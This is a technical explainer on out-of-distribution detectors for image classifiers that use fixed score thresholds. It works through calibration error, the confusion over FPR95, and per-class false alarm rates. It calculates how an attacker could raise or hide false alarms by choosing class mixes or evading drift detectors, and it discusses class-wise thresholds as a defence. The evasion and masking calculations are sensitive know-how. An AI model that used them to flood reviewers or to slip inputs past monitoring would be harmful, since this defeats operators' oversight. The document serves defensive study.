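# Manipulating the false alarm rate of out-of-distribution detectors that use fixed thresholds

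## How a fixed threshold sets the false alarm rate

Out-of-distribution detection identifies inputs that are unlike anything in a machine learning model's training data. A classifier trained only to tell skin lesions apart will label a picture of healthy skin as a lesion, because it has no other labels to choose from. An out-of-distribution detector works alongside the classifier, scoring how unusual each input is and raising an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Depending on the system, a person may then review the input, or the system may reject it.

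Researchers call inputs of the expected kind in-distribution (ID) and all others out-of-distribution (OOD). A false alarm occurs when a detector flags an ID input, and a missed detection occurs when it lets an OOD input through. The people who set up a detector can usually control only the false alarms, because they have plenty of ID examples but cannot know which OOD inputs will turn up. So they choose a score cut-off that about 5% of ID inputs exceed and keep it fixed. The false alarm rate, meaning the share of ID inputs that the detector flags, then depends on the inputs as much as on the detector. Someone who can influence the inputs, or the data used to set the cut-off, may be able to raise or lower this rate.

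### From classifier to score

For an input x and K possible classes, a classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, written ℓ₁ to ℓ_K. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one: pⱼ = exp(ℓⱼ) / Σ exp(ℓᵢ). The class with the largest probability is the classifier's answer. An OOD score S(x) reduces this output, or that of earlier layers, to a single number. Four scores are common, and each is written here so that a higher value means a more unusual input.

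- Maximum softmax: S(x) = −max pⱼ. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that classifiers tend to give OOD inputs a lower top probability than ID inputs.
- Maximum logit: S(x) = −max ℓⱼ, the same idea without the softmax step, which *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) put forward as a baseline for large classifiers.
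- Energy: S(x) = −T log Σ exp(ℓⱼ/T), where T is a constant called the temperature. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed it because in theory it follows the probability density of the inputs, meaning how likely such inputs are to occur, and because it suffers less than softmax from overconfidence on OOD inputs. It never differs from the maximum logit score by more than T log K.
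- Nearest-neighbour distance: the distance from the input's feature vector, taken from the classifier's second-to-last layer and scaled to length one, to the k-th closest feature vector in the training data. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, used k = 50 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

The choice of score affects how well a detector can tell in-distribution inputs from OOD ones. Liu and colleagues compare a CIFAR-10 photograph with a picture of a house number, which is OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The images' top softmax probabilities are 1.0 and 0.99, so very few cut-offs would separate them, while their energies are −11.19 and −7.11. However, the choice of score does not affect the intended false alarm rate. Even a detector that scored inputs at random would flag 5% of them with the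 right cut-off.

### From scores to a threshold

To place the cut-off, the engineer takes a calibration set, a sample of ID examples that played no part in training the classifier, and computes their scores. The threshold τ is roughly the 95th percentile of those scores. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, give the exact rule. Their detector looks for adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a classifier, but the thresholding is the same. For n calibration scores and a target false alarm rate α:

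k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

τ = the k-th smallest calibration score

The detector flags x whenever S(x) > τ. Its false alarm rate is the probability that it flags an ID input that arrives during use.

With 200 calibration scores and α = 5%, k is 191. If a new ID input's score is exchangeable with the other 200, meaning that every ordering of the 201 scores is equally likely, then it is equally likely to take any of the 201 ranks. Ten of those ranks lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 10/201, or just under 5%.

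That argument assumes exchangeability, so later ID inputs have to come from the same source as the calibration set, in the same proportions and through the same cameras and preprocessing. Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* that almost all earlier work on OOD detection made this assumption without stating it. They also note that small departures from it matter because ID inputs usually make up most of the traffic. With 100,000 ID inputs a day, a 5% false alarm rate means 5,000 false alarms, and each additional percentage point adds 1,000.

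Yun and colleagues measured how image alterations affect the false alarm rate with no attacker involved. They set a threshold on clean CIFAR-10 images and then applied it to altered ones. Changes in brightness and contrast barely affected the rate, which was 5.22% and 4.68% respectively, and blurring raised it to 6.46%. Gaussian noise raised it to 35.00% and pixelation to 78.78%. Setting a new threshold on images with the matching alteration brought all five rates back to between 4.50% and 5.36%, without any change to the score function.

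### How far chance alone moves the rate

Even when the assumption holds, the 5% is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineer might have collected, and any one set gives a rate somewhat off that target. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains this for conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that set thresholds in the same way. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that when no two scores tie, the true rate follows a Beta distribution with variance of about α(1 − α)/(n + 2). For n = 200, the variance is about 0.05 × 0.95 / 202, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. Roughly 19 calibration sets in 20 would then produce a true rate between 2.5% and 8%.

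Yun and colleagues tested this on their own detector. They drew 100 calibration sets of each size and checked every threshold on the same 5,000 held-out images. The second column below shows the values calculated from the formula, and the other two show their measurements.

| Calibration examples | Predicted standard deviation (points) | Measured false alarm rate (mean ± standard deviation) | 95th percentile of measured rates |
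|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 | 5.25% ± 2.00 | 8.32% |
| 250 | 1.4 | 5.04% ± 1.17 | 7.04% |
| 500 | 1.0 | 5.50% ± 0.89 | 7.12% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 5.31% ± 0.59 | 6.20% |
| 2,500 | 0.4 | 5.51% ± 0.25 | 5.76% |

The measured spread is slightly smaller than predicted, most clearly for the largest sets, probably because every set came from the same pool of 5,000 images and the large ones overlap heavily. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction* suggests that about 1,000 calibration examples are enough for most purposes, which leaves an error of around 0.7 points.

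More traffic does not reduce this error. Once the engineer fixes the threshold, a detector that happens to have a 7% false alarm rate will keep it. With 200 calibration points, a 7% rate is therefore weak evidence of tampering, and chance could also explain a one-percentage-point shift caused by an attacker. The actual rate, measured on a large sample in normal use, is a much better baseline than the nominal 5%.

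### Two meanings of "false positive"

Many OOD papers call ID inputs "positive", so their false positives are OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepted, rather than false alarms as in most fields. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) follow this usage in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. They report that their detector, ODIN, cut the false positive rate from 34.7% to 4.3% at a true positive rate of 95%, which means that it missed far fewer OOD images. The false alarm rate was 5% before and after, because it is one minus the true positive rate. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, call OOD inputs positive, so their false positives are false alarms.

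Both groups shorten the measure to FPR95, and the figures can look alike. Liu and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 33.01% for the energy score on CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and colleagues report 34.9% for maximum softmax on the same ID images. Applied to 10,000 ID inputs and 1,000 OOD inputs, the two results come out very differently:

| Source | "Positive" means | FPR95 | False alarms among 10,000 ID inputs | Missed among 1,000 OOD inputs |
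|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | ID | 33.01% | 500 | 330 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | OOD | 34.9% | 3,490 | 50 |

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, warned that FPR95 refers to different metrics depending on which class is treated as positive, and found papers that never state their choice. Later papers are still inconsistent. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines FPR95 as the share of OOD samples mistaken for ID, but describes it as a sign of a model's "propensity for false alarms". *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, treats OOD samples as positive but measures the false positive rate at the point where 95% of ID data pass, which, taken literally, is always 5%. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026)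 still treats ID samples as positive. Below, FPR95 means the missed detection rate when 95% of ID inputs pass.

### Why AUROC does not register the change

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the most widely reported measure in the field. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. Hendrycks and Gimpel adopted it because it requires no choice of threshold, and they showed that it stays the same whichever class is treated as positive. However, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while a false alarm depends on where a score falls relative to τ.

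Suppose that ID scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores follow the same distribution centred on 3. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of ID inputs and misses 8.8% of OOD inputs. Adding 0.5 to every score without changing the threshold raises the false alarm rate to 12.6% and lowers the missed detection rate to 3.2%. Subtracting 0.5 from the original scores instead lowers the false alarm rate to 1.6% and raises the missed detection rate to 19.6%. The AUROC is 98.3% in all three cases because the order of the scores doesn't change.

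Real detectors behave the same way. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ran ODIN on CIFAR-10 with two different thresholds. The first flagged 5% of ID images and missed 50.92% of the OOD house-number images. The second, tuned on a separate set of OOD images, flagged 19.56% of ID images and missed 17.00% of the house-number images. The AUROC is 89.90% in both cases because it is calculated across all thresholds.

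FPR95 also doesn't show when the false alarm rate has changed. Benchmarks normally reset the threshold on the ID test data so that exactly 95% of it passes, which fixes the false alarm rate at 5% however far the scores have drifted. To measure a change, a tester has to apply the old threshold to the new data and count the false alarms.

### What an attacker can change

The false alarm rate is the probability that S(x) > τ for an ID input x, so an attacker can change it through the inputs, the score S or the threshold τ. The simplest method is to send more inputs from ordinary classes that set off more false alarms than others, which raises the overall rate without altering any image. An attacker can also perturb an input, making a small deliberate change that can move its score across the threshold. Another method is to tamper with the data that set the threshold or the score, by planting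 examples in the calibration set or among the stored vectors that a nearest-neighbour detector searches. Finally, some detectors keep learning from the inputs they receive, so an attacker can feed them examples that gradually move the threshold or the score.

An attacker might raise the false alarm rate to waste reviewers' time or, where an alarm leads to a refusal, to lock out legitimate users. Guarrera and colleagues suggest that attackers could also inject so many false alarms that the whole system becomes less sensitive to real OOD inputs. They simulated changes in the mix of classes but did not carry out such an attack.

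An attacker may want to lower the false alarm rate partly because the operator will see the drop as an improvement. If the attacker lowers the rate by raising the threshold, OOD inputs pass more easily, as in the bell-curve example, and the attacker can hide something among them. If the attacker changes only the mix of ID inputs, the threshold stays the same and each OOD input is as likely to trigger an alarm as before, but there are fewer false alarms. Suppose 300 OOD inputs set off alarms on a day with 100,000 ID inputs. If the new mix has lowered the false alarm rate from 5% to 4.7%, the ID inputs set off 4,700 alarms instead of 5,000. The operator still counts 5,000 alarms in total and may see nothing odd.

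Moving the threshold changes every user's chance of a false alarm. An attacker who perturbs only their own inputs, or floods the system with unusual but legitimate ones, adds alarms to their own traffic without changing that chance for anyone else.

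## Changing the mix of classes

A detector that applies one threshold to every class usually flags inputs from some classes more often than others. The engineer's 5% target is an average over the classes in the calibration set, so the actual false alarm rate can change when some classes become more common and others rarer. Researchers call this change in class frequencies label shift, as long as the inputs within each class stay the same. An attacker can cause it by sending genuine, unaltered inputs from well-chosen classes.

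### The overall rate as a weighted average

Let pⱼ be the share of ID inputs that belong to class j, and fⱼ the probability that the detector flags an input of that class. The overall false alarm rate is then

F = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + p_K f_K

Label shift changes the class shares but not the false alarm rate fⱼ within each class. The overall rate F is the average of the fⱼ weighted by those shares, so it always lies between the lowest and highest fⱼ. An attacker who controls the whole mix can reach either limit by sending only the class with that rate, and any value in between by mixing those two classes.

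Most attackers can only add inputs to a stream that other people also use. If the injected inputs make up a share e of the new total, and the detector flags a fraction a of them, then

new rate = (1 − e) × old rate + e × a

Rearranging this gives the share of traffic that the attacker needs:

e = (target rate − old rate) / (a − old rate)

Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020) applied the same averaging argument to a classifier's mistakes in *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, gets about 24% of images wrong overall on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, but about 80% wrong in some classes. An adversary who picks the mix of classes can therefore raise its overall error rate far above 24%. The researchers limited how far the adversary's mix could stray from the original and calculated the most damaging mix within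 that limit. Even at the tightest of the three limits they plotted, that mix was concentrated on a few hard classes. They calculated these results on a validation set and did not send the mixes to a working system.

### How far apart the classes are

Guarrera and colleagues measured the pass rate of each class for seven image classifiers, using a single threshold that let 95% of ID images pass. The table shows their results for the maximum logit score, converted to false alarm rates. WideResNet, DenseNet and AlexNet are network designs.

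| Classifier | Classes | Lowest class rate | Highest class rate | Standard deviation across classes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 10 | 2.5% | 8.8% | 1.89 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 10 | 1.7% | 11.1% | 2.52 |
| House numbers, WideResNet | 10 | 3.3% | 9.0% | 1.61 |
| German traffic signs, AlexNet | 43 | 0% | 24.1% | 5.52 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 100 | 0% | 16.2% | 3.01 |
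| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 100 | 0% | 17.5% | 3.43 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 1,000 | 0% | 27.1% | 4.82 |

The energy score gave similar results, and its highest rate on ImageNet was 30.3%. Two detectors that learn from examples what ID outputs look like did much worse on traffic signs. A nearest-neighbour detector flagged 67.5% of the signs in its worst class, and a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary that separates ID examples from everything else, flagged 99.2%. These two detectors also missed 49% and 83% of OOD inputs on average, so an engineer would have had good reason not to use them anyway.

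The 27.1% for ImageNet is partly due to chance, because it is the highest of 1,000 measured rates, each based on about 50 test images. If the detector's true rate were 5% for every class, the highest measured rate would typically be 16% to 18%, or eight or nine false alarms in 50 images. The measured figure is well above that, so the classes do differ, but the worst class's true rate is probably somewhat below 27.1%. The 8.8% for CIFAR-10 is more reliable because each class has 1,000 test images, which reduces the standard deviation due to chance to about 0.7 percentage points.

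These figures are also approximate because Guarrera and colleagues grouped images by the class the classifier predicted, which isn't always the true one. Some of the alarms in the worst group may come from misclassified pictures of something else. If so, an attacker who sent clear pictures of the group's class would set off fewer alarms than the table shows.

Guarrera and colleagues trace the differences to the logits, which tend to be higher for some classes than for others, so a cut-off that suits one class is too strict for another. This happens even on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the classes are about equally common. Classes that are scarce in the training data tend to look most like OOD inputs. *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) examined a classifier trained on a version of CIFAR-10 with few horses and ships,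 and found that the feature vectors of these two classes overlapped heavily with those of OOD images. The paper suggests that the classifier makes less confident predictions for these classes because it has seen few examples of them. Miao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning*, also report that detectors often treat rare classes as OOD.

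An attacker who doesn't know the per-class rates could therefore start with the rarest classes. The engineer may not have noticed a high false alarm rate in these classes, because they hardly affect the overall rate. A class that makes up 0.5% of the calibration set and has a 27.1% false alarm rate contributes only 0.14 percentage points to the overall rate of 5%.

The gap can be even wider in medical images. Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, built a detector for microscope slides of mouse liver, with healthy tissue and several known kinds of lesion as ID classes. With a single threshold, it flagged 0.07% of healthy tissue and 28.08% of the known lesions as OOD. By the weighted average, the false alarm rate would be about 0.35% on a slide where lesions cover 1% of the tissue, and about 2.9% where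 they cover 10%. A drug that damages the liver could cause this eightfold rise without any attacker.

### Random mixes and chosen mixes

Guarrera and colleagues also simulated label shift for the CIFAR-10 WideResNet. In each trial they drew two random mixes of the ten classes, one for the data used to set the threshold and one for the data in use, with every possible mix equally likely. Over 100,000 trials, the false alarm rate typically differed from 5% by about one percentage point. The spread grew as the two mixes became less alike.

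A short calculation gives almost the same figure. If every mix of K classes is equally likely, the standard deviation of the overall rate is σ/√(K + 1), where σ is the standard deviation of the per-class rates. For this classifier σ is 1.89 points, which gives 0.57 points. The calibration mix is random too, so multiplying by √2 gives the final figure of about 0.8 points.

For the ImageNet classifier, the same formula gives only 0.2 points, even though its per-class rates vary more than twice as much, because high and low rates largely cancel out in a random mix of 1,000 classes. But an attacker who sent only the worst class would push the rate 22 points above the target. In these measurements, the classifier with the most classes was the least exposed to accidental label shift but one of the most exposed to deliberate shift. Random simulations are a reasonable guide to ordinary changes in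 traffic but a poor guide to what an attacker could do. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) makes a similar criticism of standard testing, which assumes that data in use will have the same distribution as the data collected during design.

### How much traffic an attacker needs

To double a 5% false alarm rate using inputs from a class with a 27.1% rate, the attacker needs to supply (10 − 5)/(27.1 − 5), or about 23%, of all traffic. On a system that receives 100,000 ordinary inputs a day, that means adding about 29,000. If the worst class has a rate of 8.8%, the attacker cannot double the overall rate even by supplying every input. The table applies the formula to several of the measured rates.

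| Detector | Rate of worst class | Share of traffic to reach 6% | Share of traffic to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 WideResNet, maximum logit | 8.8% | 26.3% | impossible |
| Traffic signs, maximum logit | 24.1% | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| ImageNet, maximum logit | 27.1% | 4.5% | 22.6% |
| Traffic signs, nearest neighbour | 67.5% | 1.6% | 8.0% |
| Traffic signs, one-class support vector machine | 99.2% | 1.1% | 5.3% |

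Whether 23% is realistic depends on how much traffic other users send. A single client might easily supply that share for a small internal tool, but could hardly do so for a popular public service. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) tests attackers of similar size, who control 20% to 50% of the data in a batch, against models that keep adjusting themselves to their inputs. With a fixed threshold, however, the false alarm rate returns to 5% once the extra traffic stops, so the attacker has to keep sending it.

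The ceiling on the rate does not protect reviewers, because their workload depends on the number of alarms. With the 8.8% class, about 57,000 extra inputs a day would produce 5,000 extra alarms and double the reviewers' work, while raising the overall rate only to 6.4%. An attacker who sent an ordinary mix of classes would need 100,000 extra inputs to do the same, so picking the worst class reduces the number of inputs needed by a little over 40%. With the 27.1% class, about 18,500 inputs would be enough.

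These limits also assume that the attacker sends typical examples of a chosen class. An attacker who can find out which images set off alarms, perhaps because the system visibly rejects them, can send similar ones instead. The fraction a could then approach 100%, and about 5.3% of the traffic would be enough to double the false alarm rate on any of these classifiers.

### Lowering the rate

If an attacker supplies a fraction e of the traffic, all from a class that the detector never flags, the false alarm rate falls to (1 − e) times its old value. An attacker who supplies half the traffic could halve a 5% rate. For the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, the rate cannot go below 2.5%, the rate of its least-flagged class. Four of the seven classifiers had at least one class with no alarms in the test data, which suggests that their minimum rates are near zero. For ImageNet this is weak evidence, because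 a class with a true rate of 5% has about an 8% chance of producing no alarms in 50 images.

Adding such inputs spreads the same number of alarms over more traffic, which can hide a rise in the alarm rate caused by real OOD inputs. In the table below, 2,000 OOD inputs arrive in one day and the detector catches half of them.

| Situation | Inputs | Alarms | Share of inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
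| Ordinary day | 100,000 | 5,000 | 5.0% |
| 2,000 OOD inputs arrive | 102,000 | 6,000 | 5.9% |
| The attacker also adds 18,000 inputs that are never flagged | 120,000 | 6,000 | 5.0% |
| The attacker instead replaces 20,000 ordinary inputs with ones that are never flagged | 102,000 | 5,000 | 4.9% |

In the third case, an operator who watches only the share of flagged inputs would notice nothing wrong, but one who counts alarms would see 1,000 more than usual. In the fourth case, the count is also normal. The fourth case is harder to arrange because the attacker has to replace existing traffic, but a large customer could do it by changing what they send.

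In all three cases with OOD inputs, the detector still catches 1,000 of the 2,000. The masking affects the operator's statistics, but a reviewer who opened all 6,000 alarms would still find those 1,000 inputs among them. A simulation in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) similarly changes the false alarm rate without changing the missed detection rate. Halfway through, it moves the ID scores closer to the OOD scores and leaves the OOD scores alone. For a threshold that misses 5% of OOD inputs, the simulated distributions imply that the false alarm rate rises from 16.4% to 19.6%.

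Some experimental evidence suggests that a change in the mix of classes can hide a later problem, though it comes from monitoring a classifier's accuracy. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) tested a monitor that raises an alarm when the F1 score moves unusually far. The F1 score combines how many of the positive cases a classifier finds with how often its positive answers are right. After the positive class had shrunk to 5% of the stream, the relationship between inputs and labels also changed. The monitor should have raised an alarm, but it did so in only 3% to 19% of runs. The experiment used two classes and had a correct label for every input, and few OOD detectors have such labels when in use.

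### Checking whether the mix explains the rate

An operator can correct for the mix by calculating the expected rate from the calibration set's per-class false alarm rates and the share of recent inputs that the classifier assigns to each class. In the third row of the table, the expected rate would be about 4.25%, assuming that the classifier spreads the OOD inputs over its classes much as it does ordinary ones. The observed rate is 5.0%, and with 120,000 inputs that gap is far too large to be chance. This check needs accurate per-class rates, which are hard to get for rare classes.

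Raising an alarm whenever the mix changes would be less useful, since the mix often changes without any manipulation. Zhang, Batista and Salil S. (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, mention medical diagnoses, which vary by time and place, and social media posts, whose subjects follow trends. Their method estimates the current mix without labels, updating the estimate after each input, and works with any classifier that outputs probabilities. It assumes that the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so OOD inputs in the stream could make the estimate wrong.

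An attacker may also be able to hide the change from a drift detector, a program that compares two stretches of a data stream and raises an alarm if they differ. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, proved that many drift detectors miss some changes in the mix of two sources. If the mix follows a cycle exactly as long as the detector's window, every window has the same average mix, so the detector finds no difference. In their experiments, a detector with a window of 100 inputs missed the drift in a cyclic stream when its fixed reference window was also 100 inputs long, but detected it when the reference window was 150.

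To stay hidden, the attacker therefore has to know the window lengths and accept a weaker attack. If the average mix in every window is unchanged, so is the average false alarm rate. The attacker can only produce bursts of alarms separated by quiet spells. These might still overwhelm reviewers for an hour, but they would not raise the rate for the day.

### Effects on decisions, and the nearest published attack

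Changing the mix of classes doesn't change the decision on any individual input, so any harm comes from how people or automatic rules respond to the overall figures. If a system shuts down its classifier whenever more than 8% of inputs are flagged, an attacker who can send inputs from the class with the 27.1% false alarm rate could trigger the shutdown with about 14% of the traffic. If nobody acts on the overall rate and handling alarms uses no resources, the attack achieves nothing. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes a similar indirect harm, in which planted data causes false drift alarms and the operator wastes scarce labelling effort on them.

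No one appears to have published a demonstration of an attack that manipulates a fixed-threshold OOD detector by changing the class mix. The traffic shares above were calculated from the per-class rates that Guarrera and colleagues measured.

The closest published experiment concerns network intrusion detection. *Random Partitioning Forest for Point-Wise and Collective Anomaly Detection* (Marteau, 2020) describes a "flooding attack", in which someone sends legitimate data close to the detector's decision boundary to raise the false alarm rate. Marteau tested it on artificial two-dimensional data, with 1,000 ordinary points, 10 malicious points and 50 legitimate points near the malicious cluster. Those 50 points made up less than 5% of the legitimate data, but they raised the equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where the false alarm rate equals the miss rate) from 8.6% to 16.9%.

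This rise differs from what a fixed threshold would have produced, because the equal error rate is measured at a threshold that depends on the data. With the original threshold, the false alarm rate could have reached at most 13%, which would have required the detector to flag all 50 added points. AUROC also fell, from 93.9% to 85.6%. It doesn't depend on a threshold, but it is an average over ID inputs, so changing their mix can change it.

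Marteau's detector has a second score, whose equal error rate rose only from 0% to 0.7% under the flood. This score divides the space of possible inputs into small regions and compares how often inputs land in each one during use with how often they did in training. Because the comparison needs a group of inputs, an operator would have to collect a window of recent inputs before using the score on live traffic.

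## A separate threshold for each class

Guarrera and colleagues proposed giving each class its own threshold to remove the differences between classes that make the overall false alarm rate depend on the mix of classes.

### How the scheme works

The classifier and the score stay as they are, and only the cut-off changes:

1. The engineer runs the calibration inputs through the classifier and groups them by predicted class.
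2. Within each group j, the 95th percentile of the OOD scores becomes the threshold τⱼ.
3. When a new input x arrives, the detector looks up the predicted class j and raises an alarm if S(x) > τⱼ.

Each group should then have a false alarm rate of about 5%. If every fⱼ in the weighted average equals α, the overall rate is α(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K), which is always α because the shares add up to one. An attacker who sends ordinary inputs from a single class triggers alarms at the same rate as everyone else, however much traffic they send.

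The scheme needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works when the engineer cannot see inside the model. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) uses the same approach to reject unknown species, with the same percentile for every class. But class-wise thresholds do not always equalise the false alarm rates. *UDFS* (2025), a system for classifying encrypted network traffic, starts from a percentile for each class but tightens the threshold for classes that are hard to tell apart. Those classes will produce more false alarms, which gives an attacker a reason to choose them.

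### Results and cost

Guarrera and colleagues compared the two schemes on seven classifiers. The table gives their results for the maximum logit score, with missed detections averaged over several collections of OOD images.

| Classifier | Per-class false alarm rates, class-wise thresholds | Missed detections, single threshold | Missed detections, class-wise thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 5.0% to 5.1% | 39% | 42% |
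| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 5.0% to 5.1% | 39% | 39% |
| House numbers, WideResNet | 5.0% to 5.1% | 8% | 8% |
| German traffic signs, AlexNet | 5.0% to 6.7% | 33% | 35% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 5.0% to 6.1% | 73% | 71% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 5.0% to 6.2% | 72% | 69% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 5.1% to 10.0% | 57% | 65% |

False alarm rates vary far less between classes than under a single threshold, where the worst ImageNet class reached 27.1%. Missed detections increase only slightly except on ImageNet, where the class-wise detector misses 80 more of every 1,000 OOD images, even though it flags slightly more than 5% of images in every class. This is likely because classes with low logits get a looser threshold, and OOD images, which also tend to have low logits, are often assigned to those classes.

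Separate thresholds can also improve detection. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) shows this for systems that draw a box around each object in an image. It groups the boxes by size and by whether they touch the image border. In its simplest example, half the boxes are small and half are large. ID scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on 10 for small boxes and 0 for large ones, and OOD scores are 2 higher in each group. A single threshold flags 10% of small ID boxes and no large ones and, by calculation, catches 38% of OOD boxes. A threshold for each size flags 5% of ID boxes in both groups and catches 64% of OOD boxes. The gain depends on OOD scores being higher in the groups where ID scores are higher.

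### Signs that the thresholds came from the test images

The class-wise results for CIFAR-10 vary less than they should by chance. Guarrera and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points across the ten classes, but with 1,000 test images per class, chance alone should produce about 0.7 points. For ImageNet, with about 50 images per class, they report 0.63 points when chance should produce about 3. Around 77 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes should also have had no alarms, but no class passed more than 94.9% of its images.

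Setting the thresholds on the test images themselves would produce figures like these. Cutting 1,000 scores at their 95th percentile leaves 95.0% of them below the cut, or 94.9% if rounding excludes one more image. These are the highest and lowest pass rates in the CIFAR-10 results, and no class of any of the seven classifiers passed more than 95.0%. The paper describes a separate validation set as the usual practice, but its appendix lists only test sets. It does not report reusing the test images, so the reuse is an inference from the numbers.

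If the inference is right, the 0.03 points reflect rounding rather than how the thresholds would perform on new images. Thresholds set on 1,000 separate images per class would give true rates with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. That is well below the 1.89 points measured under a single threshold, so the scheme should work for CIFAR-10. The benefit is much less certain when classes have few examples.

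### A class with 50 calibration examples

For n = 50 and α = 5%, the rule for placing a threshold gives k = ⌈51 × 0.95⌉ = 49, so the threshold is the second-highest of the 50 scores. The false alarm rate averages 2/51, or 3.9%, but it depends heavily on where the two highest scores fall. Its standard deviation is 2.7 percentage points, and about 19 in 20 such classes would have a true rate between 0.5% and 10.6%.

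The false alarm rates of ImageNet classes under a single threshold had a standard deviation of 4.82 points. This combines about 3 points of random error from the small test groups with about 3.7 points of real differences between classes, since independent errors add as squares. Class-wise thresholds set on 50 images each would replace those differences with 2.7 points of random error, a modest improvement. The worst of 1,000 classes would then typically have a true rate of 17% or 18%. An attacker who found that class would need it to make up about 45% of the traffic to push the overall rate to 10%, compared with 23% under a single threshold.

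Guarrera and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot set a meaningful threshold for a class with very few examples, and leave the problem to later work. With fewer than 19 examples and a 5% target, even the highest calibration score is too low to serve as the threshold. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) describes the usual convention of making the threshold infinite. An OOD detector that followed this convention would never raise an alarm for an input assigned to that class, so an attacker could avoid detection by getting OOD inputs assigned to it. Some OOD inputs concentrate in one class even without an attacker. When Guarrera and colleagues gave a CIFAR-100 classifier pictures of house numbers, it assigned most of them to a single class.

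An engineer can guard against an unluckily low threshold by setting a stricter target. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) shows how to keep the true false alarm rate at or below α with a chosen probability. For 50 examples, a 5% limit and 90% confidence, the threshold must be the highest of the 50 scores. The false alarm rate then averages about 2%, and the detector misses more OOD inputs.

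Another option is to pool similar classes. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) groups classes whose scores have similar distributions and computes one threshold per group. In tests on four image collections with up to 1,000 classes, this usually came closer to the target rate in each class than existing methods did. The tests used prediction sets, which are lists of plausible labels for an input, rather than OOD alarms. Pooling gives each threshold more data, but classes within a group can still have different false alarm rates.

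*GHOST* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the score for each class and keeps a single threshold. For each class, the method computes the mean and standard deviation of every feature over the correctly classified training images. It then divides an input's highest logit by the input's total deviation from the predicted class's means, measured in standard deviations. A low result marks the input as unusual. A mean is easier to estimate from a few examples than a 95th percentile, and the method uses the training set, which is usually much larger than the calibration set. However, Rabinowitz and colleagues measured how evenly classes kept their correct classifications at a given missed detection rate, so their results do not show that false alarm rates would be equal across classes.

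### Predicted classes and true classes

Even with unlimited calibration data, the scheme's protection against label shift is only approximate, because label shift changes the shares of the true classes while the detector selects thresholds by predicted class. For example, the images that the classifier labels "cat" include some dogs. If dogs become more common, they will make up a larger share of that group, and its false alarm rate will change.

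The false alarm rate usually rises, because misclassified inputs tend to have high OOD scores. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) found that misclassified CIFAR-10 images behaved much like real OOD images across a range of thresholds. Suppose a detector flags 3% of the correctly classified images in a group and 43% of the misclassified ones. If 5% of the group is misclassified, the overall rate is 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 43% = 5%. If a new mix raises the misclassified share to 15%, the rate becomes 9%.

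An attacker could therefore choose the classes the classifier most often gets wrong, such as the ImageNet classes where ResNet-50 has an error rate of about 80%. With the same illustrative rates of 3% and 43%, the detector would flag 35% of the images from such a class, even though every threshold was set for a 5% false alarm rate.

*Beyond Deepfake vs Real* (2025) sets thresholds for detecting faked faces using only correctly classified examples. This controls the false alarm rate for correctly classified inputs but doesn't solve the problem, because misclassified inputs still add false alarms. The thresholds may also be too strict because they are set on training examples, and classifiers tend to be more confident on those than on new inputs.

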